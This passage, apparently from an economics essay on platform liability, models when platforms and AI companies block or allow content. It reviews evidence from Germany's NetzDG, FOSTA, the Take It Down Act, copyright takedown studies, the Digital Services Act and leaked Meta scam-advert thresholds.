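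Setting the firm's formula equal to the planner's gives h = b + r/H. In this example the firm would have to pay about 53% of the harm, rather than 50%, to choose the right threshold.

Spier and Van Loo describe several ways platforms earn money from people who do harm. Fraudulent advertisers and sellers of dangerous goods pay them directly. Malicious users add to the audience that advertisers pay to reach, and a conspiracy theory or fake sex video can keep other users on the site longer. The 2023 version of Hua and Spier's *Holding Platforms Liable* gives the example of children's games on Apple devices. Regulators complained that young children were spending large sums in the games without their parents' knowledge, and Apple kept 30% of the sales. In 2019 the US government alleged that Facebook's enforcement of its rules against app developers "was influenced by the financial benefit" that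 the violators provided.

For an AI company, r depends on how the company responds to a flag. If a fraudster pays $20 a month, the company loses almost nothing by refusing one request, unless the fraudster cancels, but it loses the whole subscription by banning the account. The company may therefore refuse requests more readily than it bans accounts.

### How much of the harm should a platform pay for?

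Hua and Spier model a platform that is free for users but charges businesses for each interaction with a user, as a social network charges advertisers. Some businesses are safe and others are harmful. A harmful business gains more from each interaction than a safe one, but the damage it causes exceeds its gain. The platform cannot tell the two apart when it sets its price. It can pay to screen businesses, and it catches a larger proportion of the harmful ones if it spends more.

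For example, suppose that an advert that goes wrong does $100 of damage. Safe adverts go wrong 1% of the time and harmful ones 10% of the time. Each showing is worth $2 to a safe advertiser and $5 to a harmful one. After subtracting the expected damage, each showing of a safe advert is worth $1 to society, and each showing of a harmful one costs society $5. If advertisers never pay damages, the platform charges $2, the most a safe advertiser will pay, and harmful advertisers pay it too. The table shows what happens as the law makes the platform pay more.

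| Platform pays, per $100 of damage | Platform's result on each harmful advert | Screening |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | Gains $2 | None |
| $20 | Breaks even | None |
| $70 | Loses $5 | The right amount |
| $100 | Loses $8 | Too much |

A small amount of liability has no effect here, because the platform has no reason to screen until it expects to pay more in damages than it earns. Full liability leads to too much screening, because the platform ignores the $3 profit that a harmful advertiser loses when removed. Hua and Spier count this profit as part of social welfare. Someone who gave no weight to a fraudster's profits would prefer full liability.

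In this example, platform liability would be unnecessary if harmful advertisers had to pay more than about $35 of each $100 of damage they cause. Advertising would then be worth less to them than to safe advertisers, and the platform would earn most by charging a price that only safe advertisers would pay. But many people who do harm online are anonymous, abroad or unable to pay. American prosecutors, for example, dropped charges against Russian companies over interference in the 2016 election because the defendants faced no prospect of meaningful punishment.

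Hua and Spier also consider a platform that sometimes blocks safe businesses by mistake. They conclude that its liability should be at least as high as that of a platform that never does. This doesn't contradict Hamdani's example of the hosting company that deleted legal photographs, because that company's b was zero. Hua and Spier's platform has a b close to one, because it collects the full amount a safe advertiser would pay. Mistaken blocks are therefore expensive for it, and it screens too little.

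### When customers can protect themselves

Online shops have more reason to screen sellers than social networks do, because buyers can refuse to buy. In Hua and Spier's version for shops, buyers who know the average risk pay less when more of the products are dangerous. Sellers then earn less, and the shop can charge them less. If buyers bear all the harm, understand it, and can see how hard the shop screens, the shop bears the full cost of the harm even without lawsuits. Liability is then unnecessary and can make the shop screen too much.

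These conditions often don't hold. Children may not understand the risks, a hoverboard fire can injure the neighbours, and buyers can't easily inspect a shop's screening system. Hua and Spier find that some platform liability is useful when buyers can't observe the screening, even if they understand the risks and bear all the harm. A shop would save money by secretly screening less, without lowering the prices buyers would pay.

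Lefouili and Madio (2021), in *The Economics of Platform Liability*, likewise find that platforms have reasons to police themselves even without the threat of liability. A shop that expects repeat customers wants to keep out unsafe fakes, and a family video site loses viewers and advertisers if it shows violent material. But a platform may welcome a harmless imitation of an expensive shoe, because buyers know it is fake and like the price. This hurts the shoe company, but the platform can ignore that harm unless the company also sells a lot there. Users may also put up with a dangerous social network because leaving is useless unless their friends leave too.

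Advocates of immunity can cite Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell's argument that liability adds little to the safety of widely sold products, since buyers already avoid dangerous goods and regulators watch the market. Spier and Van Loo reply that platforms have no safety regulator of similar strength, and that users often can't see the risks or control their own habits. They cite a study that attributes about 30% of social media use to self-control problems. Even well-informed users may not give a platform the right incentives, because the platform cares most about people who are undecided about joining. If those people care less about safety than committed users do, the platform will invest too little in it.

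Spier and Van Loo also dispute the claim that liability inevitably discourages innovation and useful activity (a "chilling effect"). Automated monitoring has become much cheaper since Congress passed Section 230, and Facebook now disables over a billion accounts a year, largely automatically. Platforms already face some liability for copyright infringement, and YouTube handled more than 1.5 billion copyright actions in 2022. They cite a study of medical devices in which liability increased demand for new technology more than it discouraged innovation.

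This evidence is stronger on whether platforms can stay in business under liability than on whether lawful posts stay online. Most of YouTube's copyright actions led to content being removed, but the total does not show how many removals were mistakes. Automation can also make over-blocking worse if it lowers the cost of deleting posts but not of finding out which ones are harmless.

### Advertising and subscriptions

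In *Social Media, Content Moderation, and Technology*, Liu, Yildirim and Zhang (2021) model how a platform's source of income affects what it removes. Users range from mild to extreme in their views. They all dislike reading posts more extreme than their own, and those with more extreme views get more pleasure from posting. The platform chooses a limit on how extreme posts can be and removes those beyond it. An advertising platform earns a fixed amount per user, while a subscription platform also chooses a fee.

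Suppose reading is worth at most 0.3 on the model's scale and posting is worth nothing. If an advertising platform removed nothing, only the most extreme 37% of users would stay. If it removed the most extreme 23% of content, it would lose the people who post it but keep the other 77% of users. A subscription platform would remove the most extreme 55% of content and charge the remaining 45% of users for a milder service.

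Liu and colleagues find that advertising platforms moderate in a wider range of circumstances than subscription platforms, which are stricter when they do moderate. Both are more likely to moderate than a social planner would be, but when they do, advertising platforms remove too little and subscription platforms too much. An advertising platform may also have no reason to build a more accurate filter, because an inaccurate one lets some extreme users stay, and those users also bring in advertising revenue. In the model, a subscription platform always benefits from a more accurate filter.

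Liu and colleagues compared these predictions with the written policies of 103 social media sites. Only two sites did not moderate, and both relied on subscriptions. Sites that relied on advertising tended to have less restrictive policies. These results fit the theory but are weak evidence, since advertising and subscription sites differ in many other ways and a written policy may not describe what a site removes.

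The only harm in the model is the displeasure of other users, so we cannot use it to predict how either kind of platform treats bystanders. The argument that subscription services are stricter also does not apply directly to chatbots, because an answer normally reaches only the person who asked for it.

### Who should pay when several firms build an AI product?

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) applies similar reasoning to the release of a whole AI system. A developer chooses how novel to make an algorithm. Greater novelty makes the algorithm more useful but its side effects less predictable. The developer has no competitors and charges users everything the algorithm is worth to them, so its b is one. The developer suffers from the side effects only as one member of the public, so in a country of N households its h is 1/(N + 1). It therefore chooses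 too much novelty and has too little reason to test for side effects.

Requiring a regulator's approval before release does not fully solve the problem, because developers still have an incentive to build algorithms that are too risky. Making developers pay for all the harm they cause solves it, but only if they can pay. If the law limits their liability, they disregard the worst outcomes. Guerreiro and colleagues find that combining liability with compulsory testing on a small group comes close to the best outcome even when liability is limited, provided that testing is cheap. This is probably because testing reveals a very harmful algorithm before its general release. The developer will then withdraw it if the expected damages exceed the profit from releasing it, even if those damages are far less than the full harm.

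For many AI products, a second firm adapts a general model for hospitals, banks or law offices. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that invests in safety and performance and a specialist that can then add more of both. The two firms share the revenue, and a regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either firm or both.

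A weak rule that applies only to the specialist can make the product less safe. Laufer and colleagues call a rule weak if the minimum it sets is no higher than the level the firms would have reached anyway. Suppose that without regulation the developer would provide six units of safety and the specialist four, for a total of ten. The regulator requires the specialist's finished product to have at least nine. The developer knows that the specialist must make up any shortfall, so it provides only four units and the specialist adds five. The product now has nine units, which complies with the rule but is less safe than before. Laufer and colleagues prove that in every version of their model with quadratic costs where the unregulated firms would invest in both safety and performance, at least one weak rule reduces safety in this way.

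Suitable minimum standards for both firms can increase safety and leave both better off, because each can invest knowing that the other must contribute. In a 2026 article about the research, which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* has now published, Laufer cautions that the model does not measure the effects of any existing law or show whether liability works better than audits or taxes (Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*). The model also omits over-blocking, since its firms can underspend on safety but cannot make a product safer by refusing harmless requests.

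An expert using the product can also prevent harm by checking its answers. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, consider a doctor or lawyer who may rely on a false answer and injure a client. Liability gives the expert the right incentive to check. But the expert can't see how much the developer has invested in accuracy, so the developer gains nothing from investing unless it is also liable. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that making the expert liable is worthwhile only if it leads the expert to check, and that the developer should be liable once the technology is accurate enough to make checking unnecessary.

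Better technology can also cause harm while it is still improving, because it may lead experts to stop checking when their checks are still worthwhile. So a rule that suits today's models could be wrong for later ones.

### The two effects of competition

Competition makes over-blocking more expensive for a firm because users can switch to a rival. The earlier chatbot company had a b of 0.2, because a mistaken refusal raised the chance of losing a $200 customer by 0.1 percentage points. If better rivals raise that increase to 0.5 points, the refusal costs the company $1, as much as it costs the user, and b is one. At one percentage point, b is two. The company then loses more than the user does, because most of its lost profit goes to a competitor. Competition can therefore correct a firm that blocks too much, or lead it to block too little.

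The same pressure raises h when the victims are customers who can see the danger and leave, so competition can improve safety only to the extent that customers can compare how safe firms are. In the 2024 version of Hua and Spier's model, users observe each platform's screening, and fierce competition can make platforms screen too much. In the 2023 version, platforms choose how much to screen after users have joined. Users then expect both platforms to screen equally, and they divide evenly between the two. As a result, competition leaves screening unchanged when screening is the only way to keep out harmful businesses.

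The opposite happens when customers want something that harms other people. Buyers of imitation shoes prefer a shop that stocks them, and someone who wants a fake nude picture of a classmate prefers an image generator that will make one. A firm that refuses loses the customer to a more lenient rival, so r includes the future profit from keeping that customer. New firms with few assets may be the most lenient, because they have little to lose in court.

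Rivals also reduce the good that any one firm can do by refusing. Suppose that nine in ten malicious users whom a chatbot refuses get the same help elsewhere, as do half of the harmless users. Refusing a malicious user then prevents an average of $9.90 of the $99 in damage, and refusing a harmless user loses an average of 50 cents of the answer's $1 value. Even a firm that cared about everyone's costs would set its threshold at about 5%. If all firms chose a threshold together, and nobody could get the answer elsewhere, the right threshold would be 1%. A shared rule can therefore justify more caution than any firm would have reason to adopt alone.

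## What platforms did when law raised the cost of harmful content

If a law makes platforms pay more for the harm they let through but nothing for the lawful posts they remove, h rises while b stays the same, and the two-share model predicts more removals. Germany and the United States have passed such laws. Researchers have found it easier to measure the fall in harmful material than the loss of lawful material, because they can usually see the posts that stay up but not the ones a platform deletes.

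### Germany's fines for leaving up illegal posts

In 2017 the German parliament passed the Network Enforcement Act, known as NetzDG, after a wave of online hatred against refugees. It covered commercial social networks with at least two million registered users in Germany. When someone complained about a post, the network had to remove it within 24 hours if it was obviously illegal, and usually had up to seven days to decide less obvious cases. The law relied on existing offences, such as incitement to hatred and defamation. From January 2018, networks faced fines of up to €50 million.

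Echikson and Knodt (2018), in *Germany's NetzDG*, describe the test the government used to justify the law. Jugendschutz.net, an organisation that monitors compliance with youth-protection rules, reported 200 pieces of content to each of three platforms. YouTube removed 90% of them, Facebook 39% and Twitter 1%.

Critics expected the law to cause collateral censorship because it did not penalize platforms for deleting lawful posts. Some early mistakes seemed to prove them right. Keller, in *Internet Platforms*, reports that Twitter suspended a satirical magazine for mocking a politician, and that Facebook removed a photograph of a bikini top draped over a road sign warning of two speed bumps.

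However, the authorities could fine a network only for systematic failures. A network that reviewed a doubtful post and wrongly kept it faced little risk of a fine, so the law raised the cost of running a bad complaints system more than the cost of any single mistake. Enforcement was also much lighter than planned. Liesching, Funke and colleagues (2021), in *Das NetzDG in der praktischen Anwendung*, found that lawmakers had expected about 500 justified fine proceedings a year, but that the authorities fined nobody for mishandling complaints between 2018 and 2020. YouTube told them that it did not consider itself legally bound by NetzDG and was complying voluntarily. Under European Union rules, the country where an online service is based generally regulates it. The increase in h was therefore probably far smaller than the €50 million maximum fine suggests.

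### Hateful posts after the law

Two teams of economists have estimated the law's effect on Twitter using difference-in-differences. They compared the change in a group that was strongly exposed to the law with the change in a similar group that was less exposed. If hateful language falls by five points in the first group and two points in the second, the law's estimated effect is a three-point reduction. That estimate is right only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the law.

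Andres and Slivko (2021), in *Combating Online Hate Speech*, compared 602 followers of the far-right party AfD in Germany with 735 followers of a similar Austrian party, most of them in Austria, where NetzDG did not apply. They collected about 160,000 of these users' tweets on migration and religion from mid-2016 to mid-2019. They scored each tweet from 0 to 100 using Perspective, a Google tool that estimates how offensive a text is.

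| Average score | Germany, before | Germany, after | Comparison group, before | Comparison group, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 45.4 | 42.0 | 40.3 | 42.8 |
| Attacks on a person's identity | 59.9 | 57.4 | 52.8 | 58.6 |

In these raw averages, toxicity fell by 3.4 points in Germany and rose by 2.5 in the comparison group, a difference of 5.9. After adjusting for the user, the time, and events such as elections and terrorist attacks, Andres and Slivko estimate that the law reduced toxicity by 2.2 points and identity attacks by 2.6, each about 5% of the average. The number of tweets that were very likely to be identity attacks fell by about 11%, or one fewer per user every three months.

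Much of the raw difference comes from scores rising outside Germany, so the result depends heavily on the assumption that German scores would have risen too without the law. Andres and Slivko give some support for this assumption. They show that the two groups followed similar trends before the law, and they found no effect when they repeated the analysis as if the law had begun a year earlier. They also found no significant change in threats, which they suggest is because threats were already illegal. This explanation seems incomplete, because the other offences NetzDG covered were already illegal too.

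Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024) compared groups of German-language Twitter users in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*. They collected all 811,332 tweets from 2016 to 2019 that contained the German word for "refugee", and used about 277,000 of them in the main analysis. Among users whose earlier tweets were in the most toxic quarter, toxicity fell relative to other users by 19% of the overall average. This is roughly the difference between writing that refugee "scum" must be removed from Germany and writing that these refugees should get out. Among AfD followers, the fall was only about 5%.

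The 19% figure may be too high. People selected for unusually toxic past tweets would probably post milder ones later even without a new law, just as students with the best marks on one test tend to do less well on the next. Selecting people by the party they follow largely avoids this problem and gives an estimate close to that of Andres and Slivko, so an effect of about 5% seems more likely.

The law's effect online, even if modest, may have reduced crime offline. Jiménez Durán and colleagues found that anti-refugee crimes fell more in towns where more people followed the AfD on Facebook. An increase of one standard deviation in followers per head was associated with a further 1% fall. The effect was twice as large for attacks by several people as for attacks by one person, which suggests that the law made it harder to organise attacks online. In a separate comparison with 21 other countries,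 they estimated that the law prevented about 250 hate crimes a year in Germany. Platforms have little reason of their own to prevent such harm to bystanders.

Jiménez Durán and colleagues estimate that the law increased the number of people using the affected platforms by 8.1%, perhaps because hateful posts had been keeping others away. They caution that stricter moderation could still be unprofitable, because employing people to review complaints is expensive.

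### Deletion or self-censorship?

Both teams could study only the tweets still on Twitter when they collected their data. Hateful language might have declined because Twitter deleted more of it or because users posted less of it.

Andres and Slivko think the decline came from users holding back rather than from Twitter deleting tweets. Deletion should mainly remove the most extreme tweets, but they found the clearest change in each user's median tweet. The decline also began in 2018, but the removals Twitter reported under the law didn't rise sharply until 2019. They also cite a 2020 field experiment in which Twitter deleted only 3.5% of the hateful tweets reported to it and 2.1% of those not reported. These rates seem too low to explain the decline.

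Self-censorship can also do harm. If a user softens a lawful opinion for fear of losing an account, readers lose something that deletion counts don't include. The sentence saying that these refugees should get out of Germany scored 84 out of 100 for toxicity, but many statements of that kind are lawful. Perspective predicts how readers would react to a text, and was not designed to judge whether the text breaks German law. A lower average score could therefore mean fewer criminal posts, less lawful rudeness or both.

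Some evidence suggests that users did not broadly retreat from political debate. Jiménez Durán and colleagues found no drop in the number of tweets mentioning refugees and no sign that users were avoiding controversial subjects. Andres and Slivko found no effect on tweets about subjects other than migration and religion. But neither team examined the deleted posts, so neither could estimate how many were lawful.

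### What the removal statistics leave out

NetzDG required networks to publish figures on complaints twice a year. The German government collected them in *Praktischer Regulierungseffekt des Netzwerkdurchsetzungsgesetzes* (2021), its answer to a question from members of parliament. The table gives the share of reported items, or of complaints in Twitter's case, that led to removal.

| | First half of 2018 | Second half of 2020 |
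|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 21.2% (362 of 1,704) | 29.0% (1,276 of 4,401) |
| YouTube | 27.1% (58,297 of 214,827) | 22.7% (73,477 of 323,792) |
| Twitter | 10.8% (28,645 of 264,818) | 14.6% (118,797 of 811,469) |

Echikson and Knodt, who studied the 2018 figures for the think tank CEPS, concluded that the law had not led platforms to delete posts without first checking them. The figures rule out the most extreme prediction, that platforms would delete whatever anyone complained about, but a low removal rate is compatible with a great deal of over-blocking. Suppose a platform receives complaints about 100 posts and removes 21. If only ten of the 100 are illegal, at least 11 of the removals are mistakes. If 40 are illegal, all 21 removals could be correct, which would leave 19 illegal posts online.

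The results also depend on who complains. In a European Commission exercise shortly before the fines took effect, Facebook, YouTube and Twitter removed all of the roughly 200 items that two accredited German organisations reported. A few months later, the same companies rejected most complaints from the public. The organisations may have chosen clearer cases, or the platforms may have trusted them more. Either explanation would fit Grimmelmann and Zhang's argument that complaints are more useful when they come from people with a duty to be accurate. However, Echikson and Knodt warn that the sample is too small for firm conclusions.

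When platforms removed reported posts, they usually did so under their own rules. All three companies first checked whether a post broke those rules and, if it did, deleted it worldwide. If it didn't, they checked it against German law and, if it was illegal, blocked it only in Germany. At YouTube, the share of removals attributed to NetzDG fell from 27.7% in early 2018 to 2.5% in late 2020. Counting only those removals would show a fall of 88%, from 16,176 to 1,865, although total removals after complaints rose by 26%.

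Echikson and Knodt suggest that companies preferred to use their own rules because this reduced their risk of legal liability. Those rules can also be broader than criminal law. If a platform widens its rules because it fears a fine, it may delete many more lawful posts, but it will report them as breaches of its rules rather than as mistakes.

Platforms remove much content for reasons that have little to do with German law. Liesching and colleagues point out that Facebook removed 26.1 million pieces of hate speech under its own rules in the last three months of 2020, and found 97.1% of its hate-speech removals without waiting for a complaint. In the second half of that year, it removed 397 items for incitement to hatred after complaints under NetzDG, the German law. The 26.1 million is a worldwide figure and the 397 covers one German complaints system, so they aren't directly comparable,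 but the gap suggests that Facebook would have done most of its moderation without the law.

Marc Liesching's team found more signs of over-blocking than signs against it. They looked at five kinds of evidence: the share of removals made under the companies' own rules, the speed of removal, the absence of fines for failing to delete, the strength of the law's safeguards, and what the companies told them. They think the threat of fines probably pushed companies to rely on their own broad rules, but accept that this is very hard to prove. An earlier evaluation for the justice ministry had called the claim of systematic over-blocking "mere speculation", and the government said it saw no signs of the problem. Liesching's team replied that the ministry's evaluation had not examined the removed content, so it could not rule out over-blocking.

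That reply is fair, but the team's evidence is ambiguous. The absence of fines could mean that platforms deleted everything doubtful or that the authorities enforced the law weakly. A deletion within 24 hours could reflect haste or an easy case. To settle the matter, lawyers would need to assess a random sample of deleted posts, ideally from both before and after the law. The available evidence is most consistent with a modest increase in caution, and some of that caution came from users.

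In *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation* (2025), Müller and Schwarz accept that deleting posts can distort public debate. They suggest using language models to soften hateful wording instead, which they think would reduce toxicity with less distortion. This is similar to an AI company having its model give a partial answer instead of refusing. Rewording a post would preserve more of what the user wanted to say, but some people might resent the platform altering their words more than deleting them.

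### FOSTA and the closure of whole services

FOSTA, a US law that took effect in April 2018, changed liability more abruptly. It made running an online service with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution a federal crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison. It also removed Section 230's protection against certain lawsuits and state prosecutions over sex trafficking.

Craigslist, a website for classified adverts, closed its American personal adverts in March 2018, two days after the Senate passed the bill and before the president signed it. The company said it could not take the risk without jeopardising all its other services. Reddit banned several forums related to sex work in the same week.

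The two-share model helps explain why Craigslist removed a whole section instead of filtering it more strictly. Personal adverts were free to post, so losing them cost Craigslist little and b was close to zero, even though many came from people looking for a date or a friend. A prosecution, however, could have threatened the entire company.

FOSTA also described no procedure that would keep an American service safe, whereas a German network could protect itself fairly well under NetzDG by running a proper complaints system. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2021 that prosecutors had brought only one case under FOSTA's new offence by March of that year. Companies seem to have reacted to the legal risk rather than to actual penalties.

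We can't tell from these closures how much lawful material disappeared from the internet overall. FOSTA also didn't cause every closure at that time. Federal authorities seized Backpage, the best-known site for sex adverts, a few days before the president signed the bill.

### A 48-hour deadline for intimate images

The Take It Down Act requires American platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, if that person did not consent to its publication. The Act also covers realistic fakes made with AI. Platforms must make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies. The removal duty took effect on 19 May 2026, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it. The FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) lists the maximum civil penalty as $53,088 per violation.

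According to the National Law Review, the law protects a platform that removes an image even if the image later proves to have been published lawfully. Suppose a platform earns ten cents from a post, and that ignoring a valid request carries a one in 10,000 chance of the full penalty. The expected penalty is then about $5.31, so the platform will remove the image if the chance that the request is valid exceeds a threshold of 0.10 / (0.10 + 5.31), or about 1.8%.

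Such a low threshold need not be excessive for intimate images, which can do severe and lasting damage, while wrongly removing an ordinary private photograph usually does little harm. If the damage were valued at $10,000 and a lawful image at $1, the planner's threshold would be about 0.01%, lower than the platform's. The law is more likely to cause excess caution when someone makes a false removal request about an image of public importance, such as a news photograph, or about an adult performer's own work. The platform has 48 hours to investigate the request and little to gain from doing so.

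Early enforcement has been active but mostly preliminary. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the FTC wrote to at least 15 leading companies before the deadline to remind them of their duties. On 20 May the FTC sent warning letters to a dozen unnamed companies that appeared not to be complying, but made no formal finding against them. In September the FTC was still asking victims to report platforms that had missed the deadline, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026).

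When the FTC (2026) announced the start of enforcement, it said its new website would accept reports about platforms that fail to act on valid removal requests or have no process for making them. Neither category includes lawful images that a platform removed by mistake, so the FTC may learn a lot about under-blocking from these complaints but very little about over-blocking.

### False notices and copyright complaints

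Researchers can measure over-removal directly by posting material they know to be lawful and then complaining about it, since any removal that follows is a mistake. Most of these tests have used copyright complaints. Section 230 has never covered copyright. Instead, the American Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 protects hosts from damages if they promptly remove material after a proper complaint. European law adopted a similar principle.

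In an early test, Christian Ahlert, Chris Marsden and Chester Yung posted part of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) with one British and one American hosting company, then complained that it infringed copyright. The British company removed it, while the American company asked for more information, including the formal statement that American law requires from complainants. In 2004 the Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom posted a text from 1871 with ten Dutch providers and complained from a free email account in the name of a made-up society. Seven of the ten took the text down. In India, Rishabh Dara sent flawed complaints to seven online services in 2011, and six of them removed more than they needed to.

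These results support the theory, but the samples are tiny and more than a decade old. The tests also used material worth almost nothing to its host. A large video site might defend a popular channel more vigorously because it shares in the advertising revenue.

The best-known evidence on real complaints is a 2016 audit by Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield. They examined a random sample of about 1,800 copyright removal requests, most of them sent to Google's search engine. Keller reports that 28% of the requests raised debatable legal claims and 4.2% were clearly wrong, because they targeted works the complainants did not own. In the whole collection from which the sample was drawn, 4.2% would be about 4.5 million web pages.

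These are the complainants' error rates, not Google's, because Google caught some of the mistakes. A debatable request can also be valid. For example, a clip in a review might or might not qualify as fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. The share of lawful pages that Google removed could therefore be well below 28%, but the audit does not establish an exact figure.

Some removal requests are simple mistakes. Keller describes a request on behalf of the musician Usher to remove a film of *The Fall of the House of Usher*, presumably after a keyword search. HBO complained about an autistic teenager's artwork because it included the phrase "winter is coming". Other requests are dishonest. Businesses use them to hide competitors, and people have forged court orders to get search results removed.

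The researchers also found that large and small services handled removal requests differently. Many smaller services received between tens and thousands of requests a year and had employees review them. Most removed material even when they were unsure whether the complaint was valid, and some granted every request to avoid legal risk, though others pushed back. Google, by contrast, went from receiving a few hundred requests a year for its search engine in 2006 to two million a day in 2016. If one employee could check 500 requests a day, Google would have needed 4,000 people to review them all by hand.

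Keller gives another reason why platforms are more cautious than rights holders. A film studio can ignore a parody that might technically infringe its copyright, but once the studio or its software complains, the platform takes a legal risk by keeping the parody online, even if a court would probably have allowed it. NetzDG spared networks most of this pressure because they risked a fine only for systematic failures, whereas a host that ignores a valid copyright complaint can be sued over that single work. This difference may explain why over-removal is easier to demonstrate for copyright than for German hate speech.

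Large platforms now rely heavily on software. YouTube reportedly spent $60 million developing Content ID, which compares uploaded videos with a library supplied by rights holders. Such systems can find copies but can't reliably detect why someone used them. They match an extremist video whether it appears in a recruitment campaign or a news report, which is presumably why YouTube's filters removed the channel of a British human rights group that was documenting war crimes in Syria. Keller expects that smaller companies, if forced to build filters without YouTube's budget, would accept many false positives to avoid liability for what they missed.

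YouTube reported that Content ID, its automated copyright system, made about 722 million claims in the first half of 2021, the first period for which it published a report. Uploaders disputed about 3.7 million of them, or 0.5%, and won 60% of those disputes, so at least 2.2 million claims, or 0.3% of the total, did not stand. Some of these may have been valid, because a claimant who doesn't reply in time loses by default. But many uploaders with good grounds never dispute a claim, so the true error rate could easily be above 0.3%. It is probably well below 60%, since people are more likely to dispute a claim when they think it is wrong. A claim also doesn't always block the video, because the rights holder can choose to leave it up and collect the advertising revenue.

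### Making platforms pay for wrongful removals

The low rate of disputes suggests that a right to object will do little by itself to correct over-removal. Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec tested a stronger remedy in a laboratory experiment, published in 2022 as *Using Experimental Evidence to Improve Delegated Enforcement*. Participants played the roles of platforms and content creators. When a platform received a complaint, it could pay to check whether the complaint was justified, or avoid liability cheaply by removing the item. Platforms removed too much lawful content, and creators contested too few of the removals.

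Fiala and Husovec then let creators take disputes to an independent body and made platforms pay for wrongful removals. Platforms made fewer wrongful removals, and creators became more willing to complain. The two-share model predicts this, since the payment raises b. The two changes also reinforce each other, because a platform has more reason to check complaints carefully if it expects creators to object.

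The experiment isolates the effect of the payment better than any study of a real platform could. But laboratory participants know they can complain and have little else to do, whereas real users might not notice that a post has been removed, or might not think it worth spending an hour filling in forms. The independent body was also always consistent about what was lawful, while real adjudicators often are not.

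The EU's Digital Services Act uses a similar idea. It has applied to all online platforms since February 2024, according to HateAid's *Mixed feelings* (2024). All but the smallest platforms must explain their removals to the users affected. Users then have six months to complain to the platform free of charge, and the platform may not leave the decision entirely to software. Users can also take the dispute to a certified independent body. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. A user who loses normally doesn't have to pay the platform's costs. The body's decision isn't binding, so a platform can pay the fees and still refuse to restore the post.

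The independent bodies often disagree with the platforms. According to the European Commission, they reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Users choose which cases to bring and are likely to pursue the ones they expect to win, so this figure doesn't estimate how often platforms make mistakes. The disputes are also very few compared with the millions of posts these platforms remove.

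The payment would affect a platform's threshold only if enough people used the system. Suppose a lost case costs a platform €100, and one in 1,000 people whose lawful posts it removes brings a case and wins. Each wrongful removal then costs it an extra ten cents on average. If the platform earns ten cents from a typical post, this doubles its b and roughly doubles a low threshold. If only one person in 100,000 brings a case and wins, the extra cost is a tenth of a cent, and the platform can ignore it.

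The Act also lets people appeal when a platform refuses to remove something they reported, so it can raise h as well as b. HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, examined how large platforms were applying the rules between April 2024 and July 2025. Its *Rights without reach* found that much reported content stayed online, that internal complaint systems often worked badly, and that independent dispute resolution was delayed. Because HateAid works with victims, it is more likely to notice harmful posts that stay up than lawful posts that are removed. But its findings and the Commission's figures both indicate that platforms' first decisions are often unreliable.

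Removal rates for reported hate speech have not risen under the new system. Szczepanski (2026), in *Online Hate Moderation*, reports that platforms removed 60.6% of the content reported in the EU's 2025 monitoring exercise, down from about 64% in 2022. The fall may partly reflect Meta's decision to loosen its moderation in 2025, or a different mix of reported posts. As with the German figures, it could mean that platforms left up more illegal posts, deleted fewer lawful ones, or both.

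## How Meta set its thresholds for scam adverts and for posts

Outsiders rarely learn both the threshold a firm uses and the costs it weighed in choosing it. Leaked documents reveal much about both for scam adverts at Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters described the documents in a Pulitzer Prize-winning series in November and December 2025. The documents cover about four years and come from teams including finance, lobbying, engineering and safety. Meta says they give a "selective view" of its work against fraud.

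### A ban at 95% and a surcharge below it

Meta's software estimates the probability that each advertiser is committing fraud. According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only when the estimate was at least 95%. Likely fraudsters below that level could keep advertising, but Meta charged them more.

Businesses compete for advertising space on Facebook and Instagram in an automated auction. Under Meta's "penalty bids" policy, a suspected fraudster had to pay more than an ordinary business to win. If an honest shop bids $10 and the penalty is 50%, a suspect must bid more than $15 to beat it. Some suspects drop out, and the rest pay extra. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the policy aimed to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests showed fewer scam reports and a slight fall in total advertising revenue. So Meta doesn't seem to have made money from the policy overall,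 although the surcharges offset some of the lost revenue.

A surcharge does less damage than a ban to an honest business that the software wrongly suspects. However, the extra money goes to Meta, not to the victims, and the fraudsters who can best afford the surcharge are probably the ones who steal the most.

Meta tolerated more violations from advertisers who spent more. It blocked a small advertiser only after at least eight flags for promoting financial fraud, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes without being blocked. The two-share model predicts this difference because wrongly banning a big customer costs Meta more. A planner would also consider that a fraudster with a large budget reaches more victims.

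The wording of Meta's rules mattered as well as the threshold, because greater certainty that something was a scam made no difference if the rules didn't cover it. When police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams, staff found that only 23% broke the company's rules. The others, which included adverts for fake concert tickets, violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter".

### What the 95% threshold implies

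Under the expected-cost rule, a threshold of 95% means a wrongful ban costs 19 times as much as a missed fraudster, because 19 / (19 + 1) is 95%. If 100 advertisers each had a 90% chance of being fraudsters, Meta would on average leave 90 fraudsters in business to spare 10 honest advertisers.

The costs in this calculation are Meta's own. A missed fraudster costs Meta its share of the damage minus the revenue from the fraudster's adverts, or hH − r. If an advertiser, honest or fraudulent, brings in $1,900, and Meta expects each missed fraudster to cost it $2,000 in fines and lost reputation, its net loss from missing one is only $100. Wrongly banning an honest advertiser loses Meta $1,900, which is 19 times as much.

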